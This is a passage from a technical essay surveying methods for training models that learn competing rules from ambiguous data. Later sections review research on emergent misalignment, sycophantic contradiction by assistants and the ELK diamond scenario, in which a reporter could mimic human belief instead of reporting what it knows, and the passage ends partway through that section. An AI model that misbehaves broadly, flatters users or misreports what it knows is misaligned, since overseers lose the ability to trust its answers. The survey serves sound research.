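Ross's solution was to train the networks together and compare the directions of their gradients. In 2018, Ross and colleagues justified this with a thought experiment about small random changes. Take two models with outputs *f* and *g*, and change an input by a small random vector **δ** whose entries are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The outputs then change by about **δ**·∇*f* and **δ**·∇*g*. Both changes average zero, and the average of their product is

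$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\nabla f)(\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\nabla g)\right]=\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g.$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two changes, σ‖∇*f*‖ and σ‖∇*g*‖, gives their correlation:

$$\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|\nabla g\|}=\cos(\nabla f,\nabla g).$$

The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the correlation is zero, and the changes are also statistically independent because they are approximately normal. The small step that raises *g* fastest then leaves *f* unchanged. Two models are locally independent if their gradients are at right angles at every input.

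Local independence training adds a penalty for each pair of models to the usual prediction losses. For *M* models, it minimizes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}L(f_m)+\lambda\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(\nabla f_a,\nabla f_b)\right],$$

where *L* is the cross-entropy, the average runs over the training inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the cosine means that opposite gradients cost as much as identical ones. This is sensible because a model and its exact reverse rely on the same features.

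| Pair of rules | Gradients | Penalty, cos² |
|---|---|---|
| "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| "*x* is positive" and "*x* + *y* is positive" | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| "*x* + *y* is positive" twice | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 |

On the quadrant data, the two axes are the only pair of straight boundaries through the centre that fits the data and avoids the penalty. If the training points fill both quadrants, a linear rule that fits them can't have a negative weight, so its gradient points along one of the positive axes or between them. Two such gradients are at right angles only if one lies along each axis.

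With larger gaps in the data, the answer is no longer unique. If all the training points lie close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the rules "2*x* − *y* is positive" and "*x* + 2*y* is positive" fit the data with a penalty of zero, just as "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive" do. The penalty doesn't favor the second pair, even though a person would be more likely to think of it.

The penalty also depends on the units of measurement. Recording *x* in a unit one third the size triples its values, and the penalty for the pair in the table's second row falls from 0.5 to 0.1. In their 2019 follow-up, Ross and colleagues recommend putting the features on a common scale first.

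Ross and colleagues call a set of accurate, locally independent models complete if no further accurate model is locally independent of them all. They measure how many distinct rules a dataset supports by the size of the largest such set. For the ten patients with two tests, the six rules that made at most one mistake would count as only two once smoothed into probabilities, because rules that differ only in their cutoff have parallel gradients. The measure can also leave out rules that people would distinguish. If *x* and *y* are test results, "*x* is positive" and "*x* + *y* is positive" are different medical claims, but they rely on too much of the same evidence to count as independent.

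### Recovering known rules

In their 2018 experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and first tried the three two-dimensional datasets on which ordinary networks had learned a mixture every time. Pairs of networks trained with the penalty recovered the original rules fairly well. The most informative pair of rules is "*xy* is positive" and "*x*² − *y*² is positive", which could not be separated by marking features. The gradients of *xy* and *x*² − *y*² are (*y*, *x*) and (2*x*, −2*y*), so their dot product is 2*xy* − 2*xy* = 0 at every point.

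On the eight-dimensional data, where four rules each used their own pair of features, four networks trained together matched the four rules very closely.

The rules were harder to separate on the dSprites drawings. The researchers trained three networks on images where scale, horizontal position and vertical position all predicted the label, and applied the penalty to the compressed representation rather than to the pixels. The two position rules separated almost perfectly. The third network did much better on scale than an ordinary network, but it still made mistakes and lost some accuracy on the training data. The compressed representation had mixed scale with both positions, so no direction in it corresponded to scale alone.

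The conditions in these tests were favorable, because the researchers knew how many rules there were and every rule fitted the data perfectly. In the first two experiments, the rules were also designed to have gradients at right angles. For dSprites, the network that produced the compressed representation had seen the whole collection without labels, including drawings on which the rules disagree. Still, the tests show that networks can learn the individual rules from data on which ordinary training produces a mixture.

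### Gains far from the training data

Older methods for building a varied set of models usually reward the models for making different predictions on the training data. In 2019, Ross and colleagues tested one such method, negative correlation learning, on two-dimensional datasets with gaps. It produced two identical boundaries when the penalty was weak, and reduced one of the networks to guessing when the penalty was strong. In a narrow range between the two, the boundaries shifted within the training data but stayed the same in the gaps. When training data is ambiguous, all the rules make the same predictions on it, so rewarding disagreement there can only make some of the models worse.

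The researchers then compared local independence training with five other ensemble methods on five standard datasets. They ran one comparison with test points set aside at random, and another in which they trained on the half of the points nearest the centre of the data and tested on points from the outer half. The table shows the AUC of each ensemble's combined predictions. Random restarts are ordinary networks that differ only in their starting weights.

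| Dataset | Random test points: restarts | Random test points: local independence | Distant test points: restarts | Distant test points: best of the other methods | Distant test points: local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
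| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Clear gains appeared only on distant test points, and on only two of the five datasets. This is roughly what one would expect, since distant points are more likely to fall where plausible rules disagree. However, the researchers chose λ and the number of models using labelled validation points, which in the second comparison also came from the outer half. A developer without labels from that region would need another way to choose these settings.

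The scores also measure the combined predictions of groups of models. A varied group can predict better than a uniform one even if none of its members follows a rule that a person could state.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Ross and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. They used over a million records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and repeated the experiment with only 1,000 training cases.

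| Data | Random restarts | Negative correlation learning | Local independence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training cases | 0.684 | 0.697 | 0.711 |
| Full dataset | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.750 |

With 1,000 cases, local independence training had the highest AUC of the six methods. On the full data it did no better than random restarts, and tuning selected the weakest penalty. Ross and colleagues suggest that small datasets allow more competing predictions, which fits the earlier point that ties produced by chance disappear as the sample grows.

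The models were more informative than these scores. Ordinary networks predicted a higher risk of death for patients with more urea nitrogen in their blood, a sign of kidney failure. But they also tended to associate high creatinine, another sign of kidney failure, with a lower risk. This confused the two intensive-care clinicians who discussed the models with the researchers. When the researchers trained two locally independent networks, one associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

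The likely reason is that the two measurements contain much of the same information. An ordinary network can give one too much weight and the other a negative weight to compensate, like the coefficients (7, −5) for two identical features. Separating the networks made this redundancy visible. This is a good example of how the method could help a reader, but it comes from a conversation with two clinicians, not a controlled study.

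Training with this method took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts because the penalty requires second derivatives. The method worked with ReLU and similar units but behaved inconsistently with units whose output levels off.

### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Local independence training computes its penalty at the training points, where all the rules give the same label. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did the same with images. Their models share a feature extractor, and the penalty is the dot product of the models' gradients with respect to the extracted features. They tested the method on collages of four pictures, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. Without the penalty, all 32 networks in each of five runs relied only on the picture of a handwritten digit, and standard regularizers did not change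 this. They report that the penalty led networks to learn patterns that ordinary training had ignored. They leave the choice among those networks to a later step.

Two methods from 2022 compare the models' predictions on unlabelled inputs instead, ideally including some from the disagreement region. Unlabelled photographs of cows in deserts, for example, are useful because a classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds will give different answers.

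Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a single network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share most of the network but each makes its own prediction. Write *ŷ*ᵢ for the prediction of head *i*. The full objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

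The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps in guessing the other. *D*ₖₗ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and in this term it is zero when the predictions are independent. The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, *p*(*y*), often the mix in the training data. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

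If the unlabelled points are spread evenly over all four quadrants, "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive" have zero mutual information, because they agree on half of the points. "*x* is positive" and "*x* + *y* is positive" agree on three quarters of the points and have about 0.19 bits of mutual information. Two identical rules have one bit if they give each label equally often.

Lee and colleagues trained two heads on this kind of data. The heads learned similar functions at first but later came to rely on different features. In a three-dimensional version, independently trained networks used a roughly equal mix of all three features. This is further evidence that ordinary training mixes evenly matched rules.

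They also tested a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in which every training image of a waterbird has a water background and every landbird a land background. The two-headed network's better head, which the researchers chose using a few labels, reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8 percent, and choosing between them in the same way gave 36.0 percent. The researchers' own implementation of the method from Teney and colleagues reached 33.4 percent.

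The advantage was less consistent when the training data contained some counterexamples. On the standard CelebA task, the two-headed network scored 55.0 percent on the worst group. An older method called JTT scored 81.1 percent when tuned with group labels, but 40.6 percent when tuned without them.

D-BAT, introduced by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second also has to fit the training data, but it pays a penalty on each unlabelled input of

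$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for label 1. If the first model gives 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71 when the second also gives 0.9 and about 0.20 when it gives 0.1.

Training models to learn different rules can recover the second of two rules exactly. With only two labels, a model that contradicts the first rule wherever the two rules disagree must be following the second. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two binary features that match the label equally well in training.

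Their experiments included images that pair a digit with a piece of clothing or a vehicle. Both parts predict the label in training, but only the clothing or vehicle does in the test. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, used for cancer detection. The table shows test accuracy, which for D-BAT is the accuracy of the better of its two models.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
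|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds (standard version) | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On digits whose colour also predicted the label in training, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3 to 90.2 percent. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, it made little difference. The "elsewhere" column for digits and vehicles shows results from a demanding test, because the unlabelled pictures included subjects such as frogs and cats but no cars or trucks. The second model still learned something about vehicles from these pictures, but much less.

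Keeping all the models can be useful even if nobody can choose between them. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five kinds of image, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary groups were often more than 90 percent confident in their answers, while the D-BAT groups were mostly less than 70 percent confident. A system could refer an input to a person when confidence is low.

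### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods depend heavily on the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules agree. They analysed the quadrant problem with straight boundaries, assuming that the first model had learned the wrong rule. They trained the models one after another for both methods to isolate the effect of the penalties.

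| Share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules agree | Second model with D-BAT's penalty | Second model with the mutual-information penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the other rule | the diagonal |
| 50% | the reverse of the first rule | the other rule |

The diagonal appears because the mutual-information penalty favors a second model that agrees with the first on half of the unlabelled inputs. If the two rules disagree on all of those inputs, the other rule agrees with the first model on none of them, while the diagonal agrees with it on exactly half. The method therefore returns the diagonal, which is a mixture of the two rules it was designed to separate.

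D-BAT has the opposite problem. If half of the unlabelled inputs come from the agreement region, its penalty also rewards contradicting the first rule there, even though that rule is right in that region. The result in the table is extreme because reversing a rule that fits the training data mislabels every training example.

In experiments on images combining digits with vehicles, each method again did best at the share predicted by this analysis, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points at other shares. A developer usually can't measure the share without knowing the rules, so they would have trouble choosing a method.

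The network's architecture and prior training also mattered. On standard tasks, replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could also choose unlabelled data that made one architecture succeed while another did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. They assumed that someone would always pick the best of the trained models, so these failures arose during training rather than from a poor choice of model.

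Pagliardini and colleagues had already noticed that if the training inputs look different from the unlabelled ones, the second model can learn to tell them apart. It can then follow the first model's rule on inputs that resemble the training data and reverse that rule on the rest. This satisfies the penalty without finding a new rule, and it makes the second model harder to interpret because it also contains a gate that switches between the rule and its reverse.

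### Different gradients without different rules

Models can also satisfy a gradient penalty without learning different rules. Ross and colleagues noticed this in image data where some pixels never change. If a corner pixel is black in every image, a model can be very sensitive to it without any effect on its predictions.

Suppose that the quadrant data has two extra features, *u* and *v*, that are always zero. One model computes *x* + *y* + 10*u* and another *x* + *y* + 10*v*. Their gradients are (1, 1, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 10), and the penalty is

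$$\left(\frac{2}{102}\right)^2\approx 0.0004.$$

By this measure the models are almost perfectly independent, but they give the same label to every input that could occur.

Models can also divide up the pixels. If neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, one model can measure an area's brightness from every second pixel and another from the pixels in between. Their gradients are at right angles, but both models follow the same rule about brightness.

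One remedy, which the researchers used on dSprites, is to compute gradients in a compressed representation of the images. Another, from the 2019 paper, keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along directions in which real inputs vary. In the example with *u* and *v*, this leaves (1, 1) for both models and raises the penalty to 1. Comparing predictions on real unlabelled inputs avoids both problems, because models that follow the same rule give the same answers.

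Researchers usually don't know how many rules to look for. With *D* features there can be at most *D* locally independent models, since at most *D* directions can all be at right angles, but that limit is far too high to be useful for images. In 2018, Ross and colleagues found that asking for too many models usually lowered training accuracy, so they suggested adding models until accuracy drops. The stopping point is less clear on real data. In the hospital study with 1,000 cases, two strongly separated models and 13 weakly separated ones gave similar improvements.

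Methods based on disagreement have a stricter limit because, with two labels, at least two of any three models must give the same answer to an input. Three or more models can still make independent predictions, but Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two with either method.

Even when the rules are successfully separated, the resulting models are still neural networks, which are hard to read. The 2018 networks had over 65,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone. The researchers could recognize the rules by plotting the networks' outputs or generating images that strongly activated them, helped by already knowing what the rules were. Local independence training could also produce several linear models, which would be easier to read, but it can't train ordinary decision trees because they have no useful gradients.

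The separated models may also still be mixtures. Suppose one model makes the same predictions as the earlier tree, which tests *x* when the irrelevant feature *z* is positive and *y* otherwise, and a second model does the reverse. Both fit the training data, and their gradients are at right angles everywhere except where *z* is zero. They also disagree on every input where the two rules conflict, and their predictions are independent if inputs are spread evenly. The 2018 and 2022 penalties are therefore all as low for this pair as for the two pure rules. In practice, such pairs are probably uncommon because training tends to produce simpler functions. In the eight-dimensional experiment, each network could have used the other six features to switch between the rules, but the networks closely matched the pure rules.

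## Using extra information to choose one rule

When every rule fits the training labels, the choice between them has to come from new labels, from what a person knows about the task, or from a preference built into the learner. Ross notes that developers usually rely on built-in preferences, such as regularization, or collect so much data that the problem stops being ambiguous. A preference for wide margins or short descriptions will always select a rule, but the task may require a different one.

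### Labels from the disagreement region

A new yes-or-no label helps only if the candidate rules disagree about the input. It then eliminates every rule that predicted the other label, which is half of the candidates if they were evenly split. Two labels allow only four combinations, so some of eight rules must predict the same pair. Three labels allow eight combinations, just enough to tell eight rules apart. In the worst case, singling out one of *K* rules therefore takes at least log₂ *K* labels, rounded up.

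The search can take many more labels. Suppose eight rules disagree only about patients with one of eight rare symptoms, and each rule treats a different symptom as a sign of illness. If a patient with the first symptom is healthy, this eliminates only one rule, so finding the right rule could take seven labels.

Twenty-seven rules correctly label the ten patients with two test scores. Each rule is a single cutoff or a pair of cutoffs joined by "and" or "or". Telling these rules apart takes at least five new labels. A patient who scores 10 on test A and 1 on test B is a good one to label first, because 14 of the rules predict illness and 13 predict health. But the true rule might not be among the 27. For example, people might actually be ill when their two scores add up to at least 11, a rule that also labels all ten patients correctly.

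| New patient | Correct label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 1 | ill | 14 |
| A = 1, B = 10 | ill | 13 |
| A = 6, B = 1 | healthy | 8 |
| A = 1, B = 7 | healthy | 2 |
| A = 7, B = 1 | healthy | 1 |

The only remaining rule is "A is at least 8, or B is at least 8". It matches all ten training patients and all five new ones, but it gives the wrong answer for 16 of the 100 possible pairs of scores. If no rule had fit all the labels, the analyst would have known that the list was incomplete, but because one did, the search seems to have succeeded. Testing this rule on 14 more patients with randomly chosen scores would have a 91 percent chance of revealing a mistake.

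Ross and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people prioritize labeling the examples on which a group of trained models disagrees. This is a sensible use of the methods for producing several models, but it can't select a rule that none of the models learned. A single wrong label can also permanently eliminate the right rule, so the labels that eliminate the most rules are worth confirming.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons during training

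Someone who knows that a feature is irrelevant has information about many inputs at once. To use such knowledge, Ross and colleagues ask a person to mark the features that shouldn't matter. The mark *A*ₙ_d_ is 1 if feature *d* should be irrelevant to training example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{n,k}t_{nk}\log p_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

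*p*ₙₖ is the predicted probability that example *n* belongs to class *k*, *t*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the *θ*ᵢ are the network's parameters. The first part is the usual cross-entropy, which Ross and colleagues call the "right answers" term. The second, the "right reasons" term, penalizes the network for responding to marked features, and the third is ordinary weight decay.

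The loss discourages irrelevant features but doesn't reward relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient at inputs far from the boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Penalizing the gradient of the log probabilities worked best in practice, and a linear classifier shows a likely reason. If a feature has weight *a* and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that probability is only 0.0099*a*, while the gradient of the sum of the two log probabilities has size 0.98*a*. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore almost disappear once the network became confident, even if the network still relied on the marked feature.

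The penalty is deliberately soft because people may mark features imprecisely. As a side effect, a model trained on ambiguous data keeps some weight on the marked feature. Suppose two identical features have weights *a* and *b*, with an ordinary penalty of *a*² + *b*² and an extra penalty of *ra*² on the marked feature. For a fixed total weight, the loss is lowest when the marked feature gets 1/(2 + *r*) of that total. This share is half with no extra penalty, a third when *r* is 1, and about 8 percent when *r* is 10.

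| Extra penalty, *r* | Share of weight on the marked feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% |

The penalty therefore moves the mixture towards the other rule without ever making it completely pure.

Ross and colleagues saw a gradual change of this kind in a neural network. They used Toy Color, the set of five-by-five-pixel images on which ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the rule about the three top pixels. They then varied λ₁ and the number of marked images, and measured the share of large gradient entries that fell on the corners and on the top pixels. The network learned a hybrid of the two rules over a wide range of settings between those that produced each pure rule.

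A weak correction can thus turn a network that follows one wrong rule into one that combines a wrong rule with a right one. Such a network may be more accurate but harder to interpret. The gradient shares don't show whether the hybrid network weighted the two rules the same way on every image or switched between them.

It took about 1,000 marked images, or 5 percent of the data, to switch the network completely. When every batch of training examples included some marked images, 50 were enough. Marks can also replace labels. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100 training images to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

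### Decoy MNIST

The tests on Toy Color measured what the network was sensitive to, while Decoy MNIST measured its accuracy when the clues conflict. Ross and colleagues added a small gray square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 for a 0, 230 for a 1, and 25 less for each following digit. In the test images, the brightness was random.

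| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, no squares | 98% | 96% |
| Digits with squares, no marks | 99.6% | 55% |
| Digits with squares, squares marked irrelevant | – | about 96% |

A network that used only the squares would have scored about 10 percent on the test, so the unmarked network must have learned something about the digits too. If it followed the digit on some images, with 96 percent accuracy, and the square on the rest, then it followed the digit on about 52 percent of the images. Alternatively, the network could have blended the two clues and given answers that neither supported. Because the task has ten labels, a count of such answers would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Ross and colleagues don't report one.

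The recovery to 96 percent is good evidence that the penalty changes the network's behavior on images where square and digit conflict. This wasn't guaranteed, because the loss includes gradients only at the training inputs. A sufficiently flexible network could ignore the squares in the training images and still use them in the conflicting ones.

The marks were easy to make because each square filled a known block of pixels. Ross acknowledges that marking is hard when individual features mean little to a person. Someone who wants a network to ignore water behind boats would have to outline the water in many photographs or use some internal representation of water.

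Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. A network that uses the misleading squares would do better on validation images that contain the same squares, so the usual method of tuning for validation accuracy could select a weaker penalty than the task requires. Ross recommends setting λ₁ so that the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. In his tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

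### Removing features after training

If a trained network's internal features are readable, a person can also decide then what it should ignore. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with biographies of professors and nurses. In their ambiguous training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The rules "this person is a nurse" and "this person is a woman" therefore gave the same labels, so a classifier's outputs on those biographies could not show which rule it had learned.

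Their classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Individual neurons in such models usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of the features have a recognizable meaning. The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

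1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same ambiguous data, in case the removal damaged the intended rule.

The first step found 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers read passages from a large collection of text that strongly activated it, and looked at which words became more or less likely when the feature was removed. They judged 55 irrelevant, such as those that promote language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

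| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group | Followed profession when gender conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

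The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of conflicts in which the classifier gives the right profession. With two labels and equal groups, this share equals the profession accuracy minus the gender agreement, plus one half. The original classifier followed gender about three times as often as profession in these conflicts, so it did not rely entirely on either clue.

The edit's success supports the same conclusion. Removing the features judged irrelevant left a classifier that was mostly right about profession, so the original must have contained usable information about both. This result is some of the better evidence that a classifier built on a language model mixes rules when its training data are ambiguous. It doesn't show whether the balance between the rules was fixed or changed from one biography to another.

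SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced labels, without using any such labels. Gender still predicted every training label, so further training could have restored the dependence on gender, but agreement with gender fell slightly instead. However, Marks and colleagues had built the dataset, so they knew which false clue it contained. In a stricter test, people who didn't know this would judge the features. The method also depends on the dictionary. At the time, the autoencoders missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the model's activity, so a rule carried by the missing part could survive the edit.

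### Choosing what a language model learns from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, creates similar ambiguities. Examples of harmful medical advice fit both "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything". Data recording which of two answers people preferred can also be ambiguous. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) uses the term "feature ambiguity" for cases where every preferred answer contains an irrelevant pattern and no rejected answer does.

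Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, blocks an unwanted concept while the model learns. Suppose that the concept corresponds to a direction **v** of length 1 in the model's internal activity **h**. The method replaces the activity with

$$\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v},$$

which has no component along **v**, so the model has to fit the examples using other information. On the quadrant data, removing the direction for *x* would force a network to learn "*y* is positive". But if the network represented only the sum *x* + *y*, removing that direction would block both rules. The method therefore needs separate directions for the rules, and a person who can recognize the unwanted one.

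A simpler method changes the prompts in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then tended to answer unrelated prompts in all-caps Spanish too. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used all capitals. When they instead used an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

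Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, but it didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

The untreated model had learned both traits, but these aren't competing rules, because one answer can be in both Spanish and capitals. A second experiment came closer to a mixture of competing rules. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the resulting model answered about 60 percent of unrelated prompts in Spanish and about 40 percent in French. These data weren't ambiguous in the strict sense, though, since the rule "answer in Spanish" didn't fit half of them. It's also unclear from the percentages whether the prompt determined the language or the model chose at random.

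The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior to misbehave much more widely. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the effect for three training sets, while the models kept the narrow behavior. But a later instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misbehavior in a model trained on insecure code, so a test without such an instruction could miss some of what the model had learned.

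### Why narrow data can teach a broad rule

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model already has a compact internal feature for general bad behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it pushes the model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four models with public weights. Turning up a single feature made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

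If such a feature exists before fine-tuning, the broad rule may be easier to learn than one restricted to medicine, because the restricted rule also needs a condition for when to apply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to reach other solutions. They found no strong case in which the model behaved better outside the training topic with a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with training regularly pushing the model towards the broad rule, though other training methods might avoid it.

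However, the broad rule doesn't apply equally everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, then scored their answers to 822 unrelated prompts for harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt's internal representation lay from the center of the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that center tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

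This resembles a mixture of rules that gives the broad rule less weight as inputs get further from the training data. Li and colleagues don't claim this, and their results don't establish it, because a harmfulness score can also fall gradually under a single rule. Their correlation may overstate how well distance predicts the response to an individual prompt, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best internal layer.

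They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent even though the content stayed the same. In one model, the internal directions associated with misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77 when they came from training on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 when they came from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Concept ablation using a direction found with one dataset therefore may not block the unwanted rule in another.

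Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far unsafe behavior spreads. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical or sports advice, then compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic, *p*_in, with the rate on another topic, *p*_out. The results lay close to a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

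where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. A smaller slope, β, means that a given increase on the training topic spreads less.

Changing weight decay or the rank of the updates (which limits how complicated they can be) had little effect on the slope, but training only the last three layers lowered it. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. If the unsafe rate on medical questions rose from 50 to 84 percent and the rate on repairs started at 10 percent, the repairs rate would rise to about 18 percent with the smaller slope and 26 percent with the larger one.

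Choosing which layers to train thus builds in a preference for a narrower rule, but it isn't a general remedy. The same restriction made little difference to sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which spread to new topics about as strongly as it appeared on the training topic. The rates alone are also not enough to identify a mixture of rules. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30 percent of questions about repairs might give them to particular kinds of question, or it might be about equally likely to give one to any repair question.

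Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of switching in *Chunky Post-Training*. They observe that developers teach assistants different behaviors from separate datasets, whose examples seldom specify exactly when each behavior should apply. The assistant's choice of behavior can then depend on superficial features of the prompt. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It could evidently do the sum but applied the behavior of contradicting the user.

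Murray and colleagues searched automatically for such failures. For unwarranted contradictions, 52 percent of the final search results for Haiku 4.5 were failures, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These are success rates for a deliberate search, so they are weak evidence of how often users would encounter the problem. The failures usually persisted after small changes in wording, which suggests a systematic gate. But the behaviors came from different examples and no single behavior fitted all the training data, so the data left the gate ambiguous.

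The findings on emergent misalignment may also depend on details of the datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but that a difference in answer length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Someone who thinks a dataset offers a choice between good and bad advice may have overlooked that it also offers a choice between long and short answers.

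### When nobody can supply the deciding labels

Sometimes people can't label the disagreement region correctly, however much time or money they have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system contains a model that predicts what a camera will show after a complicated series of actions. The model may also represent facts the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?"

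The reporter is trained on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two rules fit those cases equally well. A *direct translator* finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

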